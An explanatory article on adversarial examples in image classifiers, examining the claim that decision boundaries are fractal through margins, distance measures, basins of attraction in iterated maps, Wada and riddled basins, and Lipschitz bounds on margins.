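# Fractal decision boundaries and adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers

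## Adversarial examples, margins and the claim that decision boundaries are fractal

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it while people still see the original class. A classifier here is a program, nearly always a neural network, that gives an image one label from a fixed list. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples to 2004 work on spam-filter classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original and that the network got wrong.

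Researchers have offered several explanations for adversarial examples. One holds that the boundaries between a network's classes are fractal, meaning that they show new detail at every level of magnification, as a coastline does on more detailed maps. Every image would then lie close to a boundary.

### Images as points, labels as regions

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers are the coordinates of a single point in a space of N = 3,072 dimensions. Every possible picture of that size is a point in the same space, including pure static and every blend of a cat photograph with a truck photograph.

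A network is a function on this space that turns the point x into one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many networks end with softmax, a function that converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one and can be read like probabilities. Softmax keeps the ranking of the scores, so it does not change the label. The points that get the same label make up that class's decision region, which can have any shape and can consist of many separate pieces.

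The decision boundary between the regions is the set of inputs at which the top two class scores are equal. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the solutions of fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0, where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two scores. This equation needs the added condition that no other class scores higher, since a tie for second place doesn't change the label. A single equation in N unknowns ordinarily defines a surface of N − 1 dimensions, just as x² + y² = 1 defines a curve in the plane.

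*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the boundary without using scores. A point lies on the boundary if every ball around it contains points with different labels. For a network, the two definitions give the same boundary unless two scores tie across a whole region. But this one also applies to any other way of sorting points into groups, including human categories.

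The margin r(x) of an image x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. If r(x) is 0.3, any change smaller than 0.3 does not change the label. An attack is a search for a differently labeled point just past that distance.

### How small a small change is

Distance between images can mean several things. Call the perturbation δ, a list of N changes, one for each value in the image, and call its size ε. Three ways of measuring that size are common:

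- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, whatever happens to the other values.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all, by however much.

An attack can be small by one of these three measures and large by another. Digital images usually store each value as one of 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one step gives an L-infinity size of 0.004, an L2 size of 0.22 and an L0 size of 3,072. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 by all three measures. A margin therefore means little unless the distance is specified.

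Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a well-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For one image, they computed how the error of GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, would respond to a small change in each input value. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that raised the error. That amount corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's input scale. The network's label for the image changed, but nobody could see a difference between the two pictures.

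The same is true of other images. Paiton and colleagues searched for the closest boundary point around 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks labelled correctly. For a network with ordinary training, they report an accuracy of 95.25% with no perturbation, 51.43% at an L2 size of 0.1, 1.91% at 0.25 and zero at 0.5. That works out to 46 of the 100 images with a boundary within 0.1, 98 within 0.25, and all of them within 0.5. For comparison, the L2 distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is about 55.

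Whatever its shape, the decision boundary is close to an image in some directions and much farther away in most. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard collection, until people could barely read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Finding the exact margin of a deep network is hard. Szegedy and colleagues posed it as a minimisation problem: find the shortest δ for which the network assigns x + δ to a given class while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. They could only approximate the answer, by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the network's error with respect to the wanted class, and searching for the weight at which the label just changed. A successful attack proves that the margin is no larger than the perturbation it used,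 but a failed attack doesn't prove that the margin is larger, because a better attack might have worked. Some attacks are not designed to find the shortest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that Goodfellow's one-step method is designed for speed, so the ε at which it succeeds can be well above the true margin.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the image must be assigned to a class the attacker chose beforehand. Szegedy and colleagues ran targeted attacks on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and got it to label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per value, less than two brightness levels. With ten classes, each image has nine targeted distances, one for each wrong class, and r(x) is the smallest of them. A small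 margin therefore shows that one wrong class is close, but not how far away the other eight are.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs perturbed to raise its error, with their correct labels.

### When a changed label is an error

Crossing the decision boundary changes the label. Whether the new label is wrong depends on a separate boundary between the true categories. For photographs, the true category is in practice whatever people see in the picture.

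The literature is looser about this than one would expect. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three definitions of an adversarial example in common use. Write f for the network's label, c for the true class, x for the original image and x′ for the perturbed one:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The network's label has moved.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The new label differs from what the original image truly was.
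- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The new label differs from what the perturbed image truly is.

Erasing part of the loop of a handwritten 9 can make it read as a 4. A network that then changes its answer from 9 to 4 has correctly crossed its decision boundary. This change is a failure under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition. If the network still answers 9, it fails only under the error-region definition. If the network misclassified the original image, crossing the boundary may correct the error.

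The definitions agree when the network labels the original image correctly and the perturbed image still looks the same to people, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues (2018) state in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) includes the second requirement in its definition, so a perturbation is adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human observer, still assigns the original class. Burfitt and colleagues omit the condition and count any changed label within distance ε. This is sensible for measuring the boundary as a geometric object, but it counts boundary crossings, which are not necessarily errors.

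*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) calls the space between the boundary the network has learned and the boundary a perfect classifier would have the "adversarial volume". It argues that this volume must be very small, which fits the noise experiment above, since a few random perturbations would land in a large one. The learned boundary can pass very close to an image without doing harm if the true boundary passes through the same place.

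In practice, c(x′) is rarely known because nobody has labelled the perturbed images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post on LessWrong (a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk), argues that no program can search for adversarial examples and report that there are none, since a person has to judge whether an input looks normal. Researchers mostly keep ε small and assume that the true label has not changed. This assumption is hard to dispute for a change of one brightness level, but it needs justification for larger changes.

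Artificial tasks avoid this problem. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) trained classifiers to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself. Every picture has a definite answer, so its distance from the true boundary could be estimated. Measured in the pictures' underlying parameters, about 6% of regular samples were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the samples that the classifiers got wrong. These errors were ordinary test mistakes made without an attacker.

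### The claim, and three things it could mean

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term adversarial example, guessed at the end of their paper that such examples may be so improbable that test sets never contain them, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies close to almost every test image. A rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) lies between any two points on the number line, but a number picked at random from the line has probability zero of being rational.

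Within a year, Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the guess that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. When they moved an image of a digit steadily along their attack direction, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong labels. Their plot covered only a single line, however, and the puzzle remained. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, asked how two classes can be well separated if every member of each is close to a member of the other.

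*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) uses the word "fractal" in discussing targeted attacks. In these attacks, an attacker can start with any image, choose any other class, and find a nearby image that the network puts in that class. For example, an imperceptible change to a picture of a tabby cat makes the network classify it as guacamole with 99% confidence. Shamir and colleagues write that such attacks suggest the classes are "intertwined in a fractal-like way", with every point close to its boundaries with all the other classes at once. In CIFAR-10, every image would then be a small distance from each of the nine other classes.

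That sentence comes from their introduction, where it describes something they find mysterious and want to clear up. They don't measure a fractal dimension, and their explanation is about how few input values one needs to change. The observation also doesn't establish that the boundary is fractal, because that depends on its structure at ever smaller distances. A successful attack of size 0.25 shows that another class is at most 0.25 away, but not what the boundary looks like at a hundredth of that distance.

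A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* applied the word "fractal" to the categories themselves and argued, against some resistance, that whether a business plan succeeds is "inherently fractal" in the same way as the outcome of Newton's method. Newton's method solves an equation by repeatedly correcting a guess. The starting guesses that lead to the same solution form a basin of attraction, and for many equations the borders between these basins are fractal.

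So people who say that decision boundaries are fractal may mean quite different things, and evidence for one claim need not support the others.

(a) *The boundary a network learns is fractal.* This claim is about the function a trained network computes. A smooth boundary in N dimensions has dimension N − 1, and a fractal one has a higher dimension D because its folds continue at every magnification. "Whether the layers of a finite network can produce a fractal boundary" tests this version.

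(b) *The true boundary between categories is fractal.* This claim is about the categories themselves, such as cats and dogs or profitable and unprofitable businesses. Their boundary would be fractal even if nobody had ever trained a network. The section "Whether the true categories could have fractal boundaries" discusses this claim.

(c) *The learned boundary only looks fractal over the range of scales an attacker uses.* A boundary that is smooth at small enough scales has a cut-off scale, the smallest length at which it still shows new detail. An attacker who has to store the result as an ordinary image file cannot change a pixel value by less than 1/255. If the cut-off scale were smaller than any practical perturbation, the attacker could not tell a smooth boundary from a fractal one. Whether it is that small has to be measured, and "The measured shape of decision boundaries around images"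 reports what researchers have found.

All three also assume that a fractal boundary would put errors close to every image, which "What a fractal boundary implies about nearby errors" examines. Version (b) can explain adversarial examples only if the network also fails to follow the true boundary, and fails close to images whose class is obvious to people. If the true boundary were fractal and a network followed it perfectly, tiny changes near it would often flip the label, but every flip would be correct.

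## How repeated maps produce fractal basin boundaries

The theory of fractal boundaries comes largely from the study of iterated maps. A map is a rule that turns one point into another, and iterating it means applying it repeatedly to its own output. Under many maps, nearly every starting point ends up in one of a few final states. Colouring each starting point by its final state divides the space into regions, much as a classifier divides the space of images. The borders between these regions can be fractal even when the rule is a single short formula.

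### Attractors and basins of attraction

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby points approach when a map is applied repeatedly. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that end up there. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of such systems with code to reproduce each one, gives a tossed coin as a simple example. The two faces are the final states, and the initial kick determines which one comes up. The process is deterministic, so the same kick always gives the same face.

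*Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics* (Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán, 2009) defines a basin's boundary much as Burfitt and colleagues define a classifier's. A point is on the boundary if every ball around it contains points from more than one basin. The map also always sends a boundary point to another boundary point, so a point that starts exactly on the boundary never settles into one of the final states.

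### Stretching alone, and stretching with folds

The map S(x) = 5x − 2 on the number line leaves the point 0.5 fixed and multiplies every other point's distance from 0.5 by five at each step. Points above 0.5 go to plus infinity, and points below it go to minus infinity. If these two infinities count as attractors, the boundary between their basins is the single point 0.5, however many times the map is applied.

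The same holds for any map that keeps points in order. If x lies to the left of y, it stays to the left after every step, so if x goes to plus infinity, y does too. Each basin is then one unbroken piece, so the two cannot interleave.

Folding breaks the order. Let the map T be

- T(x) = 5x for x up to 0.3,
- T(x) = 3 − 5x for x from 0.3 to 0.7,
- T(x) = 5x − 4 for x from 0.7 upwards.

The graph rises from 0 to 1.5, falls to −0.5, and rises again to 1 at x = 1. If a point is above 1, each step multiplies its distance from 1 by five, so it goes to plus infinity. A point below 0 goes to minus infinity in the same way. The side on which a point leaves the interval [0, 1] therefore determines which infinity it goes to.

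After one step, points between 0.2 and 0.4 land above 1, and points between 0.6 and 0.8 land below 0. The map stretches each of the other three intervals, [0, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6] and [0.8, 1], over the whole of [0, 1]. Where their points end up therefore depends on later steps, and each interval contains a complete copy of the same pattern at one fifth of the size. Within [0, 0.2], for example, points between 0.04 and 0.08 land above 1 at the second step and then go to plus infinity, while points between 0.12 and 0.16 land below 0 and go to minus infinity. In the middle interval the copy is reversed, because the graph is falling there.

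Two steps leave nine undecided intervals, and n steps leave 3ⁿ, each of length 5⁻ⁿ. Their total length is (3/5)ⁿ. After ten steps there are 59,049 of them, each about a ten-millionth long, and together they cover 0.6% of the original interval.

This length shrinks to zero, but some points never leave, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, which the map keeps fixed. The points that stay forever form a Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but contains no interval. Each of these points lies inside an undecided interval at every stage, and each undecided interval contains a piece that goes up and a piece that goes down. Points that go up and points that go down therefore both lie arbitrarily close to every point of the Cantor set, which makes the set the boundary between them.

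Because the map folds, three starting points land on every point in [0, 1]. Any starting point that lands on the boundary is also on the boundary, so one boundary point implies three more, then nine, then 27. The map also stretches distances, so each step backward produces smaller copies of the boundary pattern. Under an order-preserving map, at most one starting point lands on each point, so boundary points do not multiply this way.

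A fractal basin boundary also needs at least two possible long-term outcomes. Aguirre and colleagues describe a tent-shaped map with slope 3, under which every point outside a Cantor set goes to minus infinity. The Cantor set, whose points never escape, is a fractal, but it doesn't separate basins because all the other points have the same outcome.

A map of the plane can stretch a rectangle and bend it into an S. In an example from Aguirre and colleagues, one step of such a map moves four vertical stripes out of the rectangle, two to the left and two to the right, and leaves three inside. The next step divides each of those three into seven thinner stripes in the same way, so the two basins end up as alternating stripes at every scale.

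### Box-counting dimension and the uncertainty exponent

To find the box-counting dimension of a set, cover it with boxes of side s and count the boxes that the set touches. If the count grows like s⁻ᴰ as s shrinks, then D is the dimension. Halving the boxes doubles the count for a smooth curve and quadruples it for a flat surface, which gives D = 1 and D = 2. For the slope-5 map, boxes of side 5⁻ⁿ give a count of about 3ⁿ, so

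D = ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.683.

A smooth boundary on a line would be a set of isolated points, with dimension N − 1 = 0.

Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) connected this dimension to predicting the final state. Suppose someone knows a starting point only to within a distance ε. Let f(ε) be the share of starting points that lie within ε of the boundary, where an error of that size could change the final state. For small ε, f(ε) follows a power law, f(ε) ~ ε^α, where α is the uncertainty exponent.

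Counting boxes shows how α depends on D. Covering the boundary takes about ε⁻ᴰ boxes of side ε. Each box has volume εᴺ, so together they fill a volume of about εᴺ⁻ᴰ. Hence

α = N − D.

The exponent α is 1 for a smooth boundary and less than 1 for a fractal one. Pelikan's *A dynamical meaning of fractal dimension* (1985) treats the relation between α and dimension rigorously. According to Aguirre and colleagues, the dimension obtained from α never exceeds the box-counting dimension, and the two have been proved equal for several classes of system.

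The slope-5 map has α = 1 − 0.683 = 0.317. When ε is half of 5⁻ⁿ, its uncertain share is exactly 2(3/5)ⁿ − 5⁻ⁿ. The table compares the slope-5 map with the order-keeping map S, whose boundary is one point.

| ε | Uncertain share of [0, 1], map S (no folds) | Uncertain share of [0, 1], map T (folds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 68% |
| 0.004 | 0.8% | 42% |
| 0.0008 | 0.16% | 26% |
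| 0.00016 | 0.032% | 16% |

When α = 1, cutting ε a hundredfold also cuts the uncertain share a hundredfold. For the slope-5 map, the same change in ε cuts the share only by a factor of 100^0.317, or about 4.3. To cut that map's uncertain share a hundredfold, we would need to know the starting points about two million times more precisely.

The dimension depends on the number of copies and how much each is shrunk. Three copies shrunk by a factor of 50 would give D = ln 3 / ln 50 ≈ 0.28, while a factor of only 3.1 would give 0.97. The best-known Cantor set, made by repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval, consists of two copies of itself shrunk by a factor of three, so its dimension is 0.631. *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019), which uses the exponent α to tell regular boundaries from fractal ones, gives α ≈ 0.369 for basins with this set as their boundary.

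### Measuring the exponent

Few systems allow an exact calculation, so researchers usually pick many starting points at random, follow each one to its attractor, and repeat the run from points a distance ε to either side. If the three runs don't all end at the same attractor, the starting point counts as uncertain. Repeating this for a range of ε and plotting ln f(ε) against ln ε gives a roughly straight line with slope α.

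Grebogi and colleagues studied a map with two variables, an angle θ and a number x:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + 1.32 sin 2θₙ − 0.9 sin 4θₙ − xₙ sin θₙ (modulo 2π)

xₙ₊₁ = −0.3 cos θₙ

The map has two attractors, the fixed points (0, −0.3) and (π, 0.3). Close to either one, each step shrinks a small difference in θ to about a third of its size. Elsewhere the map stretches and folds much as the slope-5 map does. Near θ = π/4 it multiplies small differences in θ by about 4.6, and near θ = π/2 it multiplies them by about 5.2 and reverses their direction. Wagemakers reports a measured boundary dimension of 1.8 and suggests using this map to calibrate measuring programs. With N = 2, α is 0.2, so ε must shrink 32-fold to halve the uncertain share.

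The forced damped pendulum, a swinging weight with friction and a regular push, shows the same effect in a simple mechanical system. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke described it in a 1987 *Science* article. With their settings, the pendulum ends up rotating either clockwise or counterclockwise on average. They measured α = 0.275 ± 0.005, which corresponds to a boundary dimension of 1.725 in the plane of starting angles and speeds. Halving the share of starting points whose outcome is uncertain takes about twelve times the precision. For a model of coupled nerve cells, *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports that ε must shrink by a factor of 10^5.6, about 400,000, to reduce the uncertainty tenfold, which corresponds to a smaller exponent, α ≈ 0.18.

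One system can have very different boundaries at different settings. In *Characterization of Fractal Basins Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Valle, Wagemakers and colleagues (2022) computed 5,511 pictures of basins for the Duffing oscillator, a particle that moves between two wells under a regular push. They varied the strength and frequency of the push. In three of their examples, the boundaries have dimensions of 1.04, 1.85 and 1.98. In the last, α is only 0.02, so halving ε removes about 1.4% of the uncertain share.

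Measuring α on a plane or even a line through the space usually gives the same value as measuring it in the whole space, because taking a slice lowers N and D by the same amount. Aguirre and colleagues' example is the kicked double rotor, two hinged rods that receive a regular kick, whose state consists of four numbers. Its fractal boundary has dimension 3.9 in the full space and 1.9 on a plane, so α is 0.1 either way. But every fractal part of this boundary also contains smooth parts. Since the dimension of a combined set is that of its highest-dimensional part, a low α for a region doesn't mean that the boundary is fractal everywhere in it.

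The power law is also hard to verify, because every measurement stops at some smallest ε. *A test for fractal boundaries based on the basin entropy* (2022) lists access to arbitrarily small scales among the method's unavoidable numerical difficulties. In the Duffing study, the pictures were 1,000 pixels wide and the boxes measured 10 to 100 pixels, a tenfold range. A boundary that became smooth only at scales well below the smallest box would have given much the same slope. The measured exponent therefore describes the boundary over the range of scales tested, and the claim that the pattern continues at ever smaller scales rests on the mathematics of the map.

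α also does not determine the size of the uncertain share. A line with one boundary point and a line with a thousand well-separated boundary points both have α = 1, but at small ε the uncertain share of the second is a thousand times larger. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) likewise warns that the exponent does not capture other relevant aspects of a boundary.

### Fractal boundaries in one piece

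The boundary of the slope-5 map is a dust of separate points, but a fractal boundary can also be one continuous curve. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) used this difference to classify fractal boundaries, and concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. One continuous example has a formula. Take

xₙ₊₁ = 3xₙ (modulo 1), yₙ₊₁ = 1.5yₙ + cos 2πxₙ.

Almost every starting point goes to y = plus infinity or y = minus infinity. After n steps, the height y equals 1.5ⁿ times the starting height plus a sum of cosine terms. The boundary is where the starting height exactly cancels that sum in the long run:

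y = −(1/1.5) cos(2πx) − (1/1.5²) cos(2π·3x) − (1/1.5³) cos(2π·9x) − …

Each term is two thirds as tall as the one before but oscillates three times as fast, so its steepest slope is twice as great. The curve has no breaks because the heights add up to a finite total, but it has no definite slope at any point because the slopes of the terms grow without limit. Its dimension is 2 − ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.63.

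The example also shows that stretching and folding don't always produce a fractal boundary. Here, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1 acts as the folding, because it maps three starting points to every x. If the map multiplied y by 4 instead of 1.5, each term would be a quarter as tall as the last and three quarters as steep, and the boundary would be smooth. This boundary is fractal only if the map stretches distances along it faster than it pushes points away from it.

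### Newton's method for z³ = 1

Newton's method gives a fractal boundary between three basins. Arthur Cayley worked on the problem of finding these basins in 1879, but according to Aguirre and colleagues, it was solved only a century later, with the help of computers.

The unknown z is a complex number, which can be drawn as a point in the plane. The equation z³ = 1 has three solutions, one at 1 and two at −0.5 ± 0.866i. They lie on a circle of radius 1 around 0, in the directions 0°, 120° and −120°. Newton's method replaces a guess z by

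z − (z³ − 1)/(3z²) = (2/3)z + 1/(3z²).

The three solutions are the attractors. When z is large, the second term hardly matters, so each step shrinks the guess to about two thirds of its size. When z is close to 0, the second term dominates and sends the guess far away.

Three guesses at a distance of 0.01 from 0, in the directions 0°, 60° and −60°, all move to a distance of about 3,333 in one step. Dividing by z² doubles the angle and reverses its sign, so the new directions are 0°, −120° and 120°. Each guess now lies on the ray through a different solution, and it stays on that ray because the equation looks the same after a turn of 120°. Some twenty steps later, the guesses are close to three different solutions. Guesses that start in the same three directions at a distance of a billionth also reach different solutions, but they take more steps. All three basins therefore meet at 0.

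The three basins also meet at many points other than 0. Three guesses land exactly on 0 after one step: −0.794 and the two points reached by rotating it 120° in either direction. The method maps a small disc around any of these guesses onto a small patch around 0, so the disc also contains points from all three basins. Three other points land on each of these guesses after one step, and the number again grows as three, nine, 27.

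For the remaining boundary points, the proof uses a theorem by Paul Montel. It implies that if Newton's method is applied repeatedly to a disc around any boundary point, however small the disc, its images together cover the entire plane except for at most two points. Each basin contains infinitely many points, so the images must reach all three basins. The disc therefore contains starting points that lead to each of the three solutions, which means that no part of the boundary separates just two basins.

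The boundary's dimension lies between 1, the value for a smooth curve, and 2, the value for a filled area. Valle, Wagemakers and Sanjuán (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Analysis of Basins of Attraction*, measured dimensions for 10,225 pictures of Newton basins. They placed boxes 3 to 33 pixels wide at random on each picture and recorded how the share of boxes containing part of the boundary changed with box size.

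### The Wada property

Three or more basins have the Wada property when every boundary point borders all of them. The basins of Newton's method for z³ = 1 have this property. The slices of a pie chart don't, because only the centre borders all of them, and any other point on an edge borders just two.

The name "Wada" comes from a 1917 paper by Kunizo Yoneyama, who credited the first example to Takeo Wada. Judy Kennedy and James Yorke introduced the idea to the study of dynamical systems in 1991, using the forced damped pendulum. Wagemakers reproduces a version of the pendulum whose three basins share one fractal boundary.

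A fractal boundary doesn't guarantee the Wada property, even with three or more basins. Aguirre and colleagues note that each pair of fractal basins usually has a different boundary. The property also concerns only points on the boundary, so it doesn't determine how far a point inside one basin is from the others.

Some maps are designed to have this property. For certain values of r, the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), settles into a cycle of three numbers. Treating three applications of the map as one step makes each of those numbers a separate attractor. The boundary between the basins of these attractors can nearly fill the line, and Aguirre and colleagues cite a measured dimension of 0.97. Wagemakers describes a two-variable map that adds a weak regular push to this three-step map, with r = 3.833. Its three basins have the Wada property.

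Researchers can test a picture of three basins for the Wada property by merging two of them into one colour. Normally, the border between those two disappears. If the Wada property holds, the whole boundary remains, because every point on it also touches the third basin. Valle and colleagues compare the boundary before and after each merger, allowing a small margin of error in pixels. Like the measurement of α, this test works at a finite resolution.

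### Riddled basins

In all the examples so far, any point that isn't on the boundary has a small ball around it that lies entirely in one basin. But in a riddled basin, every ball around every point, however small, contains a positive volume of points that belong to another basin. Aguirre and colleagues recall that other scientists were suspicious of the idea when James Alexander and co-authors introduced it in 1992.

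A simple map with two variables, x and y, shows how riddling can happen. The first variable follows the rule x → 2x (modulo 1), which moves it erratically around the interval from 0 to 1. The second variable, y, starts between 0 and 1. At each step, the map divides y by 4 if x is below ½ and doubles it otherwise. Once y reaches 1, the map doubles it at every step. Either y shrinks towards 0, or it escapes to infinity.

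For a randomly chosen x, the two cases are equally likely at each step, independently of earlier steps. On average y shrinks, but a run of doublings can carry it past 1. Let p be the probability that y ever climbs one doubling above its current value. With probability ½ it does so immediately. Otherwise it falls to a quarter of its value and must climb three doublings, which has probability p³. So p = ½ + ½p³, which gives p ≈ 0.618. About 62% of starting points escape from y = ½, and about 0.8% escape from y = 1/1,024, which is ten doublings below 1.

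Any tiny ball around a starting point whose y shrinks towards 0 also contains points that escape. Points in the ball behave almost alike at first, because their x values agree to many binary digits, but their paths separate once those digits are used up. By then y may be extremely small, but it is still above 0, so a nonzero fraction of the ball, however small, meets enough doublings to escape. The basin of y = 0 is therefore riddled. The escaping points are different, because each escapes after finitely many steps and its close neighbours escape with it. When every basin is riddled by the others, researchers call the basins intermingled.

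The example depends on several special conditions:

- The line y = 0 traps every point that starts on it.
- The motion along that line is chaotic.
- Points near the line approach it on average, but some stretches of the motion push them away.
- Points that get far enough away have another attractor to go to.

The trapping line is the hardest condition to meet. Aguirre and colleagues associate riddling with a special symmetry. Two identical coupled systems have such a symmetry, so they remain in step if they start in exactly the same state. A slight asymmetry can destroy the riddling. If the map above added a fixed amount to y at every step, even a billionth, y could never fall below that amount. Almost every starting point would then eventually go through a run of doublings long enough to escape, and the riddled basin would disappear.

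For a riddled basin, shrinking ε barely reduces the uncertain share, which levels off at a positive value. *Basin entropy* (2016) therefore assigns riddled basins an uncertainty exponent α of 0. *Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (2017) measured α ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ in one coupled system. At that value, a hundredfold cut in ε lowers the uncertain share by about three parts in a million.

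## What a fractal boundary implies about nearby errors

A fractal decision boundary doesn't necessarily lie close to most points, although pictures of fractal basins can give that impression. *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, a blog post about perturbations that fool a network on many images at once, sketches decision regions with "very wrinkly, almost fractal-like" borders. It argues that such regions have a lot of border for their size, so a randomly chosen point is probably close to a border. That may be true of a particular boundary, but some fractal boundaries leave most points with large margins, and some smooth boundaries leave hardly any points with large margins.

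### Points on the boundary and points near it

Any classifier that uses at least two labels has a boundary. If a photograph of a cat gradually blends into a photograph of a truck, the label must change somewhere. The input where it changes is a boundary point, and there are inputs with different labels arbitrarily close to it.

In *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, Turnbull and Čevora (2023) call a classifier formally unstable if, for every ε above zero, some input has a differently labelled input within distance ε. Every classifier with a boundary meets this condition, including very simple ones. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images could label an image "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Its boundary is flat. An arbitrarily small change can flip the label of an image with an average of exactly 0.5,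 but the all-black image has an L2 margin of 27.7, half the distance to the all-white image.

Turnbull and Čevora concede that formal instability does no harm as long as the unstable region is small. Every classifier has this instability, so it also can't explain why photographs in particular have such small margins. To explain that, we need to know how far the photographs are from the boundary.

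### Continuous scores give every point some room

If a classifier's scores are continuous, every input with a single highest-scoring class has a positive margin. For example, if "cat" has the highest score at an input x, then within some ball around x every score changes by less than half of cat's lead over the runner-up, so cat keeps the highest score throughout the ball. The decision regions, excluding ties, are therefore open sets. This proof doesn't depend on the shape of the boundary, so it also holds for fractal boundaries.

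A classifier with continuous scores cannot have riddled regions, because any input with a single highest score lies in an open set of inputs that share its label, and a riddled basin, as Aguirre and colleagues point out, contains no open set. *Intermingled basins* (2026) proves that a system with three attractors can have basins that all riddle one another, so that every open set contains points from all three. If a classifier's regions were like that, every input would have a margin of zero, and no distance from it would be safe. Riddling is possible in those systems because their labels depend on what happens after infinitely many steps, and a limit of continuous functions need not be continuous.

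The same proof limits the early guess by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are dense like the rational numbers. An adversarial example with a clear top score sits in a ball of inputs that all get the same wrong label, so it belongs to a set with some volume, whereas the rationals take up no space. A correctly labelled image has its own ball, so such examples cannot come arbitrarily close to it. The volumes can still be extremely small. In 3,072 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by about 10⁹²⁵, so random test images could easily miss every adversarial region.

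Exact ties are an exception. Turnbull and Čevora give an example that seems to contradict the proof. They colour each point of a square according to which of four fixed points is nearest in L1 distance, the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. They interpret a finely speckled part of their picture as a region where the colours are dense in each other. But the coordinates of each fixed point add up to 1, so all four distances are identical in two corner regions of the square. For example, each distance from (0.8, 0.9) is 0.7. The speckle covers a region of these ties, where a computer's rounding errors can decide the colour even though the scores are continuous.

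Rounding affects real networks too, though usually only for inputs very close to the boundary. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) studies one source of rounding differences. A graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order on each run, which can change the rounded total. An input that close to the boundary can then get different labels on different runs.

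### One margin for a whole set of images

Even if every image has a positive margin, the margins in an infinite collection could get arbitrarily close to zero. This cannot happen if the collection is closed and bounded and does not touch the decision boundary. A collection is closed if it contains every point that a sequence of its members converges to.

The proof uses the distance from each image to the boundary. Moving an image by d changes this distance by at most d, so the distance is a continuous function of the image. It is positive for every image in the collection because the boundary is a closed set and the collection doesn't touch it. The collection is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set attains a smallest value, so the smallest distance is positive.

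The slope-5 map from the previous section has a fractal boundary, but every point strictly between 0.2 and 0.4 goes to plus infinity. All points in the closed interval from 0.25 to 0.35 are at least 0.05 from the boundary, while the full open interval from 0.2 to 0.4 contains points arbitrarily close to it.

The result is obvious for a finite dataset, because the smallest of, say, 50,000 positive margins is positive. That margin might still be 10⁻⁹, since the theorem guarantees only that it is above zero. The theorem also may not apply to the set of all natural photographs. If a cat could change into a dog through a continuous series of realistic pictures, the series would cross the decision boundary, and some realistic picture would have a margin of zero. The theorem does apply to a closed set of clear cases, such as pictures for which the classifier's top class leads by at least a fixed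 amount.

### What the steepness of the scores guarantees

Continuity alone gives no number for the margin, but a limit on how fast the scores change does. Suppose the difference between any two scores changes by at most L per unit of distance. This L is a Lipschitz constant. If the top class at x leads its closest rival by m, no rival can catch up within a distance of m/L. Hence

r(x) ≥ m/L.

For the brightness classifier, let the score for "bright" be the average pixel value minus 0.5, and let the score for "dark" be zero. The difference between the scores changes by at most 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, per unit of L2 distance. At the all-black image, "dark" leads by 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by this maximum rate gives 27.7, which is exactly the margin.

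The inequality also holds for fractal boundaries. For example, take any set of open regions with a fractal boundary, and score each region by the distance from x to the outside of that region, which is zero if the region doesn't contain x. The top class is then the region containing x, its lead equals the margin, and L is 1. The scores change gradually everywhere, even though the boundary is fractal.

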